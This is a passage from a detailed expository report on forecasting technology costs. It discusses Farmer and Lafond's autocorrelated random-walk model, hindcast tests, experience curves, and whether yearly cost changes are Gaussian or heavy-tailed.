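For θ = 0.63 and a window of five, this gives about 171K² at twenty years instead of 100K². The estimated volatility is also too low, because neighbouring changes lie closer together than independent ones would. With these values, K̂² is on average about 18% below K². Together, the two effects roughly double the long-horizon errors in units of K̂².

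Farmer and Lafond tried using the carry-over to improve the forecasts themselves, but this reduced the errors by only a few percent, even one year ahead. The best value of θ rose from 0.26 at a horizon of one year to 0.40 at two years and 0.66 at ten. This may be a sign that one fixed θ is only an approximation.

The series are too short to estimate θ separately within each window, so the researchers used one value for all technologies and calculated it in two ways. They averaged the estimates from single series, giving more weight to technologies with more forecasts, and obtained 0.25. They also simulated whole collections of series with different values of θ, and the simulated errors were as large as the real ones when θ was 0.63.

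### Hindcasting the 53 technologies

The main test uses a window of five yearly changes, so each forecast is based on only six cost values. Farmer and Lafond chose such a short window to get many forecasts rather than to make each one accurate. They forecast each later year, up to twenty years ahead, from every possible starting year in every series, which gave 6,391 forecasts. Removing the twenty-year limit did not change the results significantly.

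These forecasts are far from independent. A series with 20 yearly values allows 105 of them. If the cost jumps between the 12th and 13th years, every forecast made before the jump for a date after it has an error that includes the jump. Seven starting years and eight target years meet this condition, so a single jump affects 56 of the 105 errors. Ordinary significance tests would treat those 56 errors as independent.

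To avoid this mistake, Farmer and Lafond test the model against surrogate data, artificial series that follow the model exactly. For each technology, they generate a series of the same length with that technology's drift and volatility and a chosen value of θ. They then hindcast the artificial collection as they did the real one, with the same overlaps, and repeat the procedure many times. The spread of the results shows how much the errors would vary by chance if the model were true.

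With θ = 0.63, the predicted average squared error agrees well with the data from three to twenty years ahead. At one and two years, the real errors are visibly larger than predicted, and at one year they reach the edge of the range that contains 95% of the simulations. With θ = 0.25, the predictions are somewhat too low from one to six years and marginally acceptable after that. With θ = 0, they are too low by about a factor of two and clearly outside the range.

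The researchers also compared the pooled error distribution with the Student t distribution. They measured the distance between the two cumulative curves in three ways and counted how many of 10,000 artificial collections had a larger distance than the real data.

| θ | Share of artificial collections further from the Student t than the real data | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 16% to 21% | Accepted |
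| 0.25 | 0.1% to 1.1% | Rejected |
| 0 | Smaller still | Strongly rejected |

The acceptance of 0.63 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had chosen that value to match the size of the same errors. They point out that one number had to fit twenty horizons at once, and that there might have been no value below 1 that did. This defence is fair for the growth of errors with the horizon, which the formula predicts well. The rejection of the simple random walk is more convincing, because nobody had tuned that model to the data.

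The distribution test is also a weak check on very large shocks. Under the Student t with four degrees of freedom, fewer than 1% of errors lie beyond five estimated units. If errors of that size were twice as frequent, each end of the cumulative curve would move by less than 0.004, and small discrepancies in the middle of the distribution could easily affect the result more. A model can therefore pass this test and still give the wrong probability for a rare jump.

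The weak fit at one year is more relevant to jumps, because one-year errors are the closest to single yearly shocks. These errors are larger than even the best-fitting model predicts. The gap could be due to chance, but heavy-tailed shocks are also a plausible cause, since they increase errors mostly at short horizons in Farmer and Lafond's simulations.

Two further checks concern the drift. At long horizons, progress was on average slightly slower than forecast, but this bias was not statistically significant up to eleven years ahead. Forecasts improved with longer windows up to 16 past changes, the longest window for which at least a third of the series could still be used, and errors shrank about as much as they should if drift and volatility were constant. If the drift had changed often, old data would have been misleading and short windows would have done better. But only the longer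 series could be used to test long windows, so this is weaker evidence for the many short chemical series.

### What remains uncertain about the model

Farmer and Lafond say that most of the series are too short to tell whether the model is well specified, meaning that its equation correctly describes the process behind the data. They would be surprised if all technologies had the same θ, since their drifts and volatilities differ so much.

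The gap between 0.25 and 0.63 is itself a reason for caution, because both methods should give about the same value if each technology followed the equation with one common θ and the estimates were reliable. Poor estimates from short series may explain the difference. The matched value may also make up for something the model leaves out, such as a drift that changes over time. Anything that makes real forecasts worse than the random walk predicts will raise the matched θ, whether or not shocks really carry over.

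Lafond and colleagues acknowledge this second role, describing the carry-over term as a simple way to capture autocorrelation and also to increase the theoretical errors until they match the observed ones. A θ of 0.63 is therefore a useful allowance for forecast error, but poor evidence that 63% of one year's surprise really carries over into the next. The lower value may be more accurate for estimating the probability of two jumps in a row, which depends on real carry-over.

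### Adding production to the random walk

A technology can get cheaper unusually fast because producers made unusually many units. Lafond and colleagues examined this possibility by rewriting Wright's law in terms of yearly changes. If x(t) is the logarithm of cumulative production, their model is

y(t) − y(t−1) = ω[x(t) − x(t−1)] + η(t)

The constant ω is the negative of Wright's exponent, so it is negative when experience reduces cost. The shocks η(t) are Gaussian and accumulate, as in the random walk.

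The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithms of cost and cumulative production. For about half of the technologies, its results showed a known warning sign of spurious regression, in which two series appear related only because both have trends. Further checks also supported modelling yearly changes instead, though the researchers did not test this choice rigorously on such short series.

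The researchers used 51 of the 53 technologies, leaving out DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production did not grow. Most records begin after production did, so the researchers had to estimate how many units had already been produced. They assumed that production had always grown at its later average rate. If g is this yearly growth rate, the cumulative total at the start is the first recorded year's production divided by g. American milk production grows by less than 1% a year, so its estimated past total is huge. Its cumulative production then grows so slowly that it takes about a century to double, and the fitted exponent implies an 83% fall in cost for each doubling. The researchers say that this way of estimating earlier production is largely untested.

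The error variance has the same structure as before:

σ²(τ + S²/Q)

Here σ is the standard deviation of η, S is the total growth of x over the forecast period, and Q is the sum of the squares of its yearly growth in the past window. If x grows by the same amount r every year, S is τr and Q is mr², so the fraction becomes τ²/m and Wright's law has the same error formula as Moore's. Experience gives a better forecast only if its growth varies, because variation makes ω easier to estimate.

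The growth of cumulative production varies very little, however, because the total includes many years of output and a single good or bad year hardly changes it. Lafond and colleagues show that if yearly production grows at a rate g with volatility s, the volatility of cumulative production is about s√tanh(g/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. With g and s both at 10%, this volatility is only 2.2%. Steady growth in demand is therefore enough to make an experience curve look like a simple trend in time.

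In the hindcasts, Wright's law was slightly more accurate than Moore's, though their errors were highly correlated and usually had the same sign. The comparison favoured Wright's law because its forecasts used the true future production. Such a small gain despite that advantage suggests that knowing production helps little with a forecast for a particular date.

The unexplained yearly volatility supports this reading. Adding production to the model lowers it from 0.099 to 0.075 for titanium sponge, the porous raw form of the metal, and from 0.153 to 0.145 for solar modules. For hard disks it rises from 0.314 to 0.364, and for most products it barely changes. Surges in cumulative production therefore do not explain most large yearly changes in cost. However, the researchers count each year's production as experience only from the following year, so the model would miss any effect of a surge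 on costs in the same year. They tried slightly different definitions of experience, and the overall results did not change much.

Autocorrelation causes the same difficulty here as in the simpler model. The carry-over in single series averages 0.19 after removing nine estimates close to 1 or −1. Matching the forecast errors suggests a value around 0.4, but the result changes with the window length and the longest horizon. Lafond and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is misspecified or that its parameters change over time. They use 0.19 for simplicity, and the observed errors are compatible with it.

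The production model is mainly useful for answering policy questions. Moore's law gives one forecast for 2040 whatever governments do, while Wright's law gives a different forecast for each level of production. Those forecasts can guide policy only if increasing production causes costs to fall. Falling costs could also cause production to rise, because cheaper products sell better. Magee and colleagues, cited by Lafond and colleagues, found that costs fell exponentially even in fields where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. The hindcasts can't establish the direction of causation because they show only that production and costs move together.

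Lafond ends his 2025 synthesis with ongoing efforts and a research agenda, so these models are not final. They currently use the same θ for all technologies, so transistors and milk can differ only in their drift and volatility.

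## How improvement rates and volatility differ between technologies

Among the 53 improving technologies that Farmer and Lafond analysed, volatility varies about fortyfold, from 0.02 to 0.83. Drift varies even more, from −0.01 to −0.84. The table shows five improving technologies and one whose cost rose. The last two columns follow from the drift and volatility, and the last one assumes Gaussian shocks.

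| Technology | Yearly values | Drift µ | Volatility K | Typical yearly change in cost | Chance that cost rises in a given year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | 79 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −2% | 16% |
| Photovoltaics | 34 | −0.10 | 0.15 | −10% | 25% |
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | 0.24 | −39% | 2% |
| DRAM | 37 | −0.45 | 0.38 | −36% | 12% |
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −0.84 | 0.83 | −57% | 16% |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +0.13 | 0.22 | +14% | 72% |

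Milk and DNA sequencing are near opposite ends of the range of improvement rates, yet their costs are about equally likely to rise in a given year, because each has a volatility about as large as its drift. The ratio for milk is rough, since the published estimates have only two decimal places. Transistors have a volatility only half as large as their drift, so their cost fell almost every year.

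### Faster technologies are noisier

Farmer and Lafond plotted the volatility of the 53 improving technologies against their improvement rate, r, which is the drift with its sign reversed. A straight line fits the points well:

K = 0.02 + 0.76r

Differences in the improvement rate account for 87% of the variance in volatility (R² = 0.87). The standard error of the slope is 0.04. A power law, K = 0.51 · r^0.72, fits somewhat less well, with an R² of 0.73 on logarithmic scales. Under the power law, a technology that improves twice as fast is about 65% more volatile.

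A jump of a given size, measured in years of progress, is more unusual in a fast-improving technology than in a slow one. This is because the fitted line relating volatility to the improvement rate has a positive intercept, which matters most for slow technologies. At an improvement rate of 0.02, the line gives a volatility of 0.035, so five years of progress in one year is 2.3 standard deviations beyond the drift. At a rate of 0.50, the same jump is 5 standard deviations beyond the drift. With Gaussian shocks, the chance of such a year is about 1 in 90 for the slow technology and 1 in 3.5 million for the fast one. If volatility K were exactly proportional to the improvement rate r, the jump would be equally unusual in every technology. With K = 0.76r, for example, it would always be 5.3 standard deviations beyond the drift.

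Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect faster-improving technologies to be more volatile, and they offer two possible interpretations. One is a trade-off between risk and return, as in financial investment. Firms may accept very uncertain research only where they expect rapid improvement, and may stop funding technologies that improve slowly and erratically. The other is that faster improvement amplifies fluctuations.

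In *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, Basnet and Magee (2016) model inventors as combining existing ideas into new ones, with all technologies drawing on the same growing pool. Each technology converts these ideas into performance at its own rate, which depends on how its parts interact and how its performance scales with size. For instance, shrinking the features of a computer chip by 10% raises the number of computations per unit of volume by more than 33%, while enlarging a blast furnace by 10% raises its output per dollar by 10% or less. The conversion rate multiplies both the average flow of ideas and the random variation in that flow, so volatility should be proportional to the improvement rate.

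Basnet and Magee cite Farmer and Lafond's result as apparent confirmation, while noting the limitations of the data. The result offers only partial support. Exact proportionality would require a power-law exponent of 1, and the estimate of 0.72 is more than four standard errors lower. If all the noise came from a shared pool of ideas, years of above-average improvement should also coincide across technologies. The fit of volatility to improvement rate cannot establish whether they do.

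A third possibility is that progress comes in separate steps. Suppose a technology takes an average of λ independent steps a year, at random times, and each step lowers the log cost by s. Its improvement rate is then λs and its volatility is s√λ. If technologies differ only in the size of their steps, volatility is proportional to the improvement rate (an exponent of 1). If they differ only in how often the steps come, volatility grows with the square root of the rate (an exponent of 0.5). The estimated exponent lies between these two values. Such steps can't be the whole explanation, because they never raise costs.

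If amplification explains the relation, a technology's yearly changes should become more erratic when its improvement speeds up. They need not under the risk–return interpretation, in which the relation comes from which technologies attract funding. Comparing technologies using one drift and one volatility for each cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### How much five series contribute to the fit

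DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, DRAM and laser diodes improve at a rate of 0.36 or more, while the other 48 technologies in the sample improve at 0.12 or less. The fitted line therefore connects a dense cluster of slow technologies with five distant points. These five account for almost 90% of the total variation in improvement rates (the sum of squared deviations from the average), and DNA sequencing alone accounts for about 44%.

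Refitting the line to the published estimates without DNA sequencing lowers the slope from 0.76 to about 0.57, but the R² only to about 0.8. The new line predicts a volatility of 0.51 for DNA sequencing, well below the recorded 0.83. But the recorded value is based on only 12 yearly changes. Even if the shocks were Gaussian, the 95% confidence interval for the true volatility would run from about 0.6 to 1.4. Because the 0.76 slope depends so much on this one short series, it is much less certain than its standard error of 0.04 suggests.

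With all five fast series removed, the slope is about 0.7, close to its original value, but the R² is less than 0.4. Even within the slow group, then, technologies that improve faster tend to be more volatile, but the improvement rate is a poor predictor of any one technology's volatility. For example, cars and phthalic anhydride, a chemical used to make plastics more flexible, both improve at 0.08 a year, but their volatilities are 0.05 and 0.15, respectively.

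Farmer and Lafond's test for significant improvement also strengthens the relation among slow technologies, because it removed the slow, noisy ones that would fit the line worst. Two of those removed, corn and onshore gas pipelines, both improve at 0.02 a year. The line predicts a volatility of 0.035 at that rate, but their actual volatilities are 0.17 and 0.14. The test would have kept a technology that was both very fast and very smooth, so it cannot explain why the sample has none.

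On balance, the evidence supports the claim that the fastest-improving technologies have much larger yearly shocks than the slow ones, but it does not justify calculating a technology's volatility from its improvement rate alone. With ten years of data on a technology, it is usually better to estimate the volatility directly.

### Wider surveys of improvement rates

*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) covers 28 technological domains, each a group of products that perform the same function using the same body of knowledge. Improvement rates in this research range from 3.1% to 65% a year, according to *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (Benson and Magee, 2018). These rates are slopes of the logarithm of performance, so at the top rate, performance almost doubles every year.

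Magee and colleagues found that an exponential trend in time fits the performance data well in all 28 domains. A power law relating performance to the number of patents fits equally well in fewer than half of them. They conclude that Moore's law better describes long-term change when the data come from many different designs, while experience curves may suit a single design made in one factory.

A technology's cost can closely fit an exponential trend even when its yearly changes are erratic. Suppose a technology follows a random walk with the drift and volatility of photovoltaics. After 30 years, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of its cost will typically have an R² above 0.9, because the accumulated trend is much larger than the accumulated noise. Yet the standard deviation of the yearly changes is one and a half times the drift, and the cost rises in one year out of four.

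In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) extended the survey to nearly every technology that appears in patents. They assigned all US patents to 1,757 domains and predicted an improvement rate for each, ranging from 1.9% to 228.8% a year. In the version published a year later, the range is 2% to 216%, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*. The slowest domain covers mechanical treatments for hair removal and wrinkles, and the fastest covers systems for exchanging information over several channels. More than 80% of the domains improve by less than 25% a year. Most of the domains that improve faster than integrated circuits rely on software and algorithms.

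Like the cost data, this distribution has many slow technologies and a few very fast ones. It also includes large fields that the cost data leave out, such as software and clinical medicine, where, according to Singh, researchers have rarely if ever measured performance over long periods.

### Predicting improvement rates from patents

Singh and his co-authors had no performance data for most of the 1,757 domains, so they estimated improvement rates from patent citations. They used a statistical relation between the two that they had calibrated on domains where both were available.

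Patents cite earlier patents, and these citations form a network. A patent's centrality measures its importance in that network, and one common version counts the chains of citations that run through the patent. In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) compared several possible predictors of improvement rates by repeatedly fitting them to some of the data and testing them on the rest. The most reliable predictor was the centrality of the patents that a technology domain's own patents cite. Domains that build on central patents improve faster, and centrality accounts for 64% of the variance in measured improvement rates.

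An earlier predictor was somewhat less accurate. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, combined the importance and immediacy of a domain's patents in one measure. It had a correlation of 0.76 with the improvement rate, accounting for 58% of the variance. The number of patents alone is a poor predictor of how quickly a domain improves.

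To predict a rate for a new domain, the researchers identify its patents, calculate their average centrality and put it into the fitted formula. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) provides the data behind the formula, including centrality measures for about 5.3 million patents granted between 1976 and 2015. The patents of those 30 domains make up less than 15% of the US total, so most of the predictions are for technologies unlike any in the calibration data. The highest predictions, above 200% a year, are also far outside the range that Magee and colleagues measured. Regression predictions also usually vary less than the true values. This regression explains 64% of the variance, so the standard deviation of the predicted rates in the calibration data is only 80% of that of the measured rates.

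These predictions are useful for comparing how fast technologies improve on average, but they contain no information about year-to-year noise. The method gives each domain a single number, in effect its drift, so cars and phthalic anhydride would ideally get the same number despite the threefold difference in their volatility. The spread of the 1,757 rates reflects differences between technologies. A domain at 216% a year is therefore not an example of a jump, since a technology could improve steadily at that rate.

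Estimating a domain's volatility requires an actual time series. Inserting the predicted improvement rates in Farmer and Lafond's regression line would give a volatility for each domain, but it would combine the errors of two regressions, and the line is based on no data beyond an improvement rate of 0.84.

### Why pooled changes look heavy-tailed

Differences in volatility can make a collection of yearly changes look heavy-tailed even if every technology in it has Gaussian shocks. This can happen, for example, if half the changes come from a technology with a volatility of 0.05 and half from one with a volatility of 0.5, even after subtracting each technology's drift.

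A common measure of tail weight is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations divided by the square of their variance. It is 3 for any Gaussian, whatever its volatility. For a pool of Gaussian technologies it is

kurtosis = 3 × (average of K⁴) / (average of K²)²

In the example, the average of K⁴ is 0.03125 and the average of K² is 0.12625. The kurtosis is therefore about 5.9, nearly twice the Gaussian value of 3. It would be 3 only if both technologies had the same volatility.

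The pool's standard deviation is the square root of 0.12625, or about 0.36, which matches neither technology's own. A fall three pooled standard deviations beyond the drift is a log change of −1.07. This is practically impossible for the quiet technology, since it equals 21 of its own standard deviations. It equals only about 2.1 standard deviations for the erratic technology, where a fall at least this large happens once in 61 years. Such falls make up about 1 in 121 of all changes in the pool, compared with 1 in 740 for a single Gaussian with the same standard deviation. For falls of at least five pooled standard deviations, the chance is about 1 in 10,500 in the pool and 1 in 3.5 million under the Gaussian.

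The effect is much larger in the real data. If all 53 technologies had Gaussian shocks with the volatilities Farmer and Lafond estimated, their 949 yearly changes would come from a distribution with a kurtosis of about 36. DNA sequencing supplies 12 of these changes but more than 80% of the sum of fourth powers. Without it, the kurtosis would still be about 15. A researcher who put all the changes into one histogram would find what looked like overwhelming evidence of heavy tails, even though no single series had heavy tails.

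A mixture of two Gaussians does not produce a power law. Far enough out, nearly all the changes come from the erratic technology, whose tail is Gaussian. In the example, the chance of exceeding ten pooled standard deviations is about 1 in 3 trillion, compared with 1 in 4,800 for a Student t with 3 degrees of freedom. But a wide and continuous range of volatilities can reproduce a power-law tail exactly. If 1/K² follows a gamma distribution across technologies, the pooled changes follow a Student t, and the histogram alone cannot distinguish heavy-tailed shocks from differences in volatility between technologies.

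### Dividing by each technology's own volatility

The remedy is to normalize each series before pooling, by subtracting the technology's own drift from each yearly change and dividing the result by its own volatility. If both drifts are zero, a change of −0.15 in the quiet technology and one of −1.5 in the erratic technology both become −3. Both technologies then follow the same Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the kurtosis of the pool returns to 3. A proper test for heavy tails examines any remaining excess of extreme values, which must come from something other than constant differences in volatility.

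Normalizing has a serious drawback when series are short, because a large jump raises the volatility estimate by which it is then divided. In a series of n yearly changes, no change can lie more than (n − 1)/√n estimated standard deviations from the average. For the median chemical series, with 13 changes, the limit is about 3.3, and it would hold even if the chemical's cost fell by a factor of a thousand in one year.

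When each series is normalized by its own standard deviation, it needs at least 27 yearly changes for any one of them to reach five standard deviations. Only six of the 53 series have that many: milk, photovoltaics, transistors, DRAM, primary magnesium and primary aluminium. A search for five-standard-deviation jumps would therefore find none in the other 47, however large their changes were.

A researcher can avoid this limit by estimating volatility from earlier years only and comparing the results with a Student t distribution, as Farmer and Lafond do in their hindcasts. This method is better for studying jumps because a jump no longer reduces its own normalized size. However, it uses the first years of every series for estimation, and moderately heavy tails are still hard to detect against the Student t.

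Normalizing also hides how large the changes in cost were. A fall of two standard deviations beyond the drift lowers the cost of milk by about 6% and that of DNA sequencing by more than 90%, but both are recorded as −2 in the pooled data. To estimate the probability of a tenfold fall in cost, one has to multiply the normalized changes by the technology's volatility, and a new technology may not have enough of a record to estimate its volatility.

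The heavy-tailed mixture is the right distribution for a forecaster who knows only that a technology is equally likely to be the quiet or the erratic one in the example. The chance of a log change of −1.07 or below is then 1 in 121. If the first year brings a change of only −0.02, the probability that the technology is the quiet one rises to about 90%, and the chance of such a large fall in the second year drops to about 1 in 620. The tails of the forecast become thinner as the record grows, even though the technology has not changed.

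Dividing a whole series by a single volatility normalizes it properly only if that volatility is constant. If a technology spends half its years with a volatility of 0.05 and half with 0.5, its yearly changes have a kurtosis of 5.9, and dividing them by the same number leaves that kurtosis unchanged. Extreme values that remain after normalization may therefore come from heavy-tailed shocks or from volatility that changes over time.

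## Are yearly changes Gaussian or heavy-tailed?

Once yearly changes are standardized, the shape of their distribution determines how likely a very large jump is. Most researchers in this field assume Gaussian shocks. No published study seems to have fitted competing distributions directly to the standardized changes, so the evidence is indirect and comes mainly from forecast errors.

### What each hypothesis predicts

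The standardized change of a technology in a given year is

z = (yearly log change − µ) / K

Under the Gaussian hypothesis, z follows a standard Gaussian for every technology and every year. Under the heavy-tailed hypothesis, z also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but extreme values are more common. Two common candidates are the Student t and the Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails. The table gives the expected number of the 949 yearly changes in the 53 improving series that fall in each range, in either direction. It assumes that all changes are independent and that every drift and volatility is known exactly.

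| Distribution of z | Within 0.5 | Beyond 3 | Beyond 4 | Beyond 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 363 | 2.6 | 0.06 | 0.0005 |
| Student t, 7 degrees of freedom | 405 | 8.9 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Laplace | 481 | 13.6 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 522 | 13.1 | 5.9 | 3.1 |

Heavy-tailed distributions also have more years with changes close to the drift. These offset the additional extreme values, since the standard deviation is the same in every row.

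Very large shocks are rare in every row. If yearly changes followed a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a researcher would need about 900 independent changes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one beyond five standard deviations. With 7 degrees of freedom, the researcher would need about 5,100.

### What Farmer and Lafond's simulations show

Farmer and Lafond report little evidence for heavy tails overall. They tested whether heavy tails could explain why real forecast errors are about twice as large as the simple random walk predicts. They simulated random walks with drift, with shocks drawn from a Student t distribution with 3 or 7 degrees of freedom, and measured how the average squared normalized error grew with the forecast horizon. The heavy-tailed shocks increased the errors mostly at short horizons. Autocorrelated Gaussian shocks increased them by a similar factor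 at all medium and long horizons, as in the real data. Farmer and Lafond concluded that heavy tails are not the main source of the discrepancy.

This pattern follows from the formula for the variance of the forecast error, K²(τ + τ²/m), where τ is the horizon and m is the number of past changes in the window. The formula holds for independent shocks with a finite variance, whether or not they are Gaussian. Heavy tails therefore do not affect the average squared error at any horizon unless the forecaster divides the error by K̂, the volatility estimated from the window.

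With heavy-tailed shocks, most five-year windows contain only quiet years, so K̂ is usually too small. Future shocks are then large relative to K̂, which increases the part of the normalized error that grows with τ. The part that grows with τ² comes from error in the estimated drift. It changes much less, because the drift error and K̂ tend to be small together in quiet windows and large together in windows with an extreme year. With a five-year window, the τ² part dominates at horizons beyond five years, so heavy tails have little effect there.

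The simulations show that heavy tails cannot explain the large errors at long horizons. They do not establish that yearly shocks are Gaussian, because a good fit at those horizons gives almost no information about how a single year's shock is distributed.

Errors at one and two years are more informative, but the preferred model fits them worst, predicting errors that are too small. Autocorrelation does little to explain this at one year. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, raising θ from 0 to 0.63 lowers the variance of a one-year error from 1.20K² to 1.16K², so autocorrelation can increase the normalized error only by making K̂ too small.

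Heavy tails would produce an excess at these horizons. This is an inference from the published figures that Farmer and Lafond do not report, and the excess is small enough to be due to chance. Recording errors could also cause it. A mistake in the latest cost distorts both the starting point of a forecast and the estimated drift. With a window of five, the forecast shifts by 1.2 times the size of the mistake at one year and by 5 times at twenty years. But the typical forecast error under the simple random walk grows about ninefold between these horizons, so the mistake is larger relative to other errors when the horizon is short. Volatility that changes over time would have much the same effect as heavy-tailed shocks. The heavy-tailed simulations had no autocorrelation, so it remains open whether a model with both heavy tails and autocorrelation would fit better than a model with only one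 of them.

### Why short series hide large shocks

It might seem simpler to ignore forecasts and look for extreme values of z in each series. But this runs into the limit of (n − 1)/√n sample standard deviations, which follows from the fact that deviations from an average sum to zero. If one change deviates by d, the other n − 1 deviations must sum to −d. Their squares are smallest when they are all equal to −d/(n − 1), so the sum of all the squared deviations is at least

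d² + d²/(n − 1) = d² · n/(n − 1)

The sample variance s² is this sum divided by n − 1, so s² is at least d² · n/(n − 1)². Taking square roots and rearranging gives

|d|/s ≤ (n − 1)/√n

In a series of 12 changes, such as the one for DNA sequencing, no change can lie more than about 3.2 standard deviations from the mean. Suppose one change lies five standard deviations from the mean of the other eleven, using the standard deviation of those eleven. When the mean and standard deviation are recalculated from all 12 changes, it is only 2.6 standard deviations out. A change of ten standard deviations becomes 3.0 and one of twenty becomes 3.1, so standardizing makes an extraordinary year almost indistinguishable from an unusual one.

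Only 17 of the 53 series, with 497 of the 949 changes, are long enough to contain a value beyond four standard deviations. Only six, with 262 changes, are long enough to contain one beyond five. Even a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom would produce fewer than one such value on average in 262 changes, so finding none would be weak evidence about the tails.

Estimating volatility from the five previous changes avoids the limit but produces the heavy tails of a Student t distribution even when all shocks are Gaussian. Few series are long enough for a much longer window. With a window of 30 changes, the 53 series allow only 82 one-year forecasts, 48 of them for the cost of milk.

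### Estimating a tail exponent

A more formal approach is to estimate the tail exponent α, where the probability of a value larger than x falls as x^−α for large x. The standard method, the Hill estimator, uses only the k largest values. It divides each by the threshold they exceed, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and takes the reciprocal. For a true power law, the standard error is α/√k.

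Using the largest 5% of 949 changes gives k = 47. With ideal data, the estimated exponent would average about 2.7 for a Student t with 3 degrees of freedom, 3.8 for a Laplace distribution and 6.0 for a Gaussian, with standard errors of roughly 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. These errors would be small enough to distinguish the Student t from the Gaussian, but an exponential tail could easily be mistaken for a power law with an exponent of about 4. A Gaussian has no power-law tail, so the estimate of 6 only reflects how little of the tail a sample of this size contains.

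The largest 5% of a typical chemical series is less than one observation, so a researcher has to pool technologies. The limit on standardized values then removes the most extreme values. Many of the chemicals also share raw materials, so 47 large changes may come from far fewer events.

Pooling normalized forecast errors does not settle whether yearly changes are Gaussian or heavy-tailed. Each error is divided by K̂, the estimated standard deviation of the changes, so a very small K̂ can produce a large normalized error even when the shocks are Gaussian. With a window of five changes, the chance that K̂ falls below a very small value ε is proportional to ε⁴ for any smooth distribution of shocks. The tail exponent of the normalized errors therefore cannot exceed 4. It is 4 if shocks are Gaussian or Laplace, and 3 if they follow a Student t with 3 degrees of freedom. Distinguishing 3 from 4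 would take well over 60 errors from the far tail, and there are only 684 one-year errors in total.

### Evidence from experience curves

The experience-curve model also assumes Gaussian shocks. Lafond and colleagues compared its forecast errors for 51 technologies with the distribution it predicts. One check converts each error to its percentile under that distribution. If the prediction is right, every percentile should be equally common. The observed errors were compatible with the model.

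This check is good at detecting error margins that are generally too wide or too narrow, but it is not designed for rare events. In a histogram with ten bars, for example, each outermost bar would contain every error beyond about 1.5 estimated units on its side, so an error of 2 would count the same as an error of 50.

Lafond and colleagues also simulated 200 technologies over 50 years with Gaussian shocks. With a window of five, the normalized errors still departed slightly from the Student t. When they used the true volatility and took only one forecast from each series, the errors matched the Gaussian prediction. Small departures in real data may therefore come from overlapping forecasts and poor volatility estimates. So they compare their results with simulated collections of technologies, and claim only that the errors are compatible with the model being correct.

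In *Wright meets Markowitz*, Way, Lafond and colleagues (2018) study how to divide investment between two technologies that get cheaper with experience. They cite the experience-curve tests to justify Gaussian shocks to the logarithm of cost, and say the shocks themselves fit a lognormal distribution fairly well. That second claim goes further than the tests, which checked pooled forecast errors rather than individual shocks.

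The assumption of Gaussian shocks matters for Way and colleagues' method, which minimizes a combination of the expected total cost and its variance. If shocks to log cost followed a Student t, both quantities would be infinite for any number of degrees of freedom, because exponentiating log cost makes its power-law tail even heavier. With Laplace shocks, the variance of the cost is infinite once the volatility reaches about 0.71. Their main example uses volatilities of 1.0 and 1.1, so the calculation would also fail with Laplace shocks. At the volatility of solar modules, 0.15 a year, replacing Gaussian shocks with Laplace ones changes the expected cost one year ahead by less than 0.01%. The shape of the tail therefore matters little for an ordinary one-year budget, but it matters greatly when volatility is high or the decision depends on extreme outcomes.

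### The Laplace distribution in firm growth

Economists have much better data on the growth of firms. *Scaling behaviour in the growth of companies* (Stanley, Amaral and colleagues, 1996) examined the yearly sales of publicly traded American manufacturers. For firms of similar size, the distribution of log growth rates had a sharp peak and straight sides when plotted on a logarithmic scale, which is the shape of a Laplace distribution.

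This shape can arise when the amount of activity varies from year to year. If a year's growth is the sum of many small independent effects, and their number is always about the same, the total is approximately Gaussian. If the number varies in such a way that the variance of the total follows an exponential distribution, the total follows a Laplace distribution. This is plausible for technologies, since some years bring many improvements and others hardly any. However, a mixture of stable and erratic firms can produce the same shape, even when each firm's growth is Gaussian.

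Firm growth also differs from technological progress, because a firm's sales can double when a competitor closes, without any change in what its product costs to make. Most cost series are averages over an entire market, and averaging makes the shocks more Gaussian. A Laplace distribution has a kurtosis of 6, but the average of ten equal producers with independent Laplace shocks has a kurtosis of 3.3, barely above the Gaussian value of 3.

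Averaging across producers is not a sufficient reason to expect Gaussian cost changes, because it works only for shocks that affect producers independently, and a shock such as an oil crisis affects them all. National output is an average over a huge number of firms, yet in *Are output growth-rate distributions fat-tailed?* (2008), Fagiolo, Napoletano and Roventini found that its growth has much heavier tails than a Gaussian in most of the rich countries they examined. The heavy tails remained after they removed outliers, autocorrelation and changes in volatility.

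### When one component dominates

A product's cost is also the sum of its components' costs, and the distribution of its yearly changes depends on how evenly the cost is spread among them. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) simulates technologies whose components depend on one another. When four components improved at the same rate, their costs remained comparable and the fluctuations in total cost stayed relatively small. When the components improved at different rates, individual cost paths fell in random steps, and the fluctuations kept growing for longer.

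When a technology's cost falls in steps, most years are flat and a few have large falls. If steps of equal size occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, the yearly changes have a kurtosis of 3 + 1/λ. This is 3.1 with ten steps a year and 13 with one step a decade. The distribution is also skewed, because the extreme values are all falls in cost. The Gaussian and Student t distributions are both symmetric, so neither allows for this skew. A technology might have a Gaussian tail for cost increases and a heavy tail for cost reductions, and a test that pools both directions would partly hide the difference.

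Solar power shows how other costs dilute a jump in the price of one component. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the 2023 cost of solar modules at $260 per kilowatt and the remaining investment cost, such as other equipment and installation, at $300 to $900. If the remaining cost is $600 and the module price suddenly halves, the total falls from $860 to $730. This is a log change of −0.16, compared with −0.69 for the module alone.

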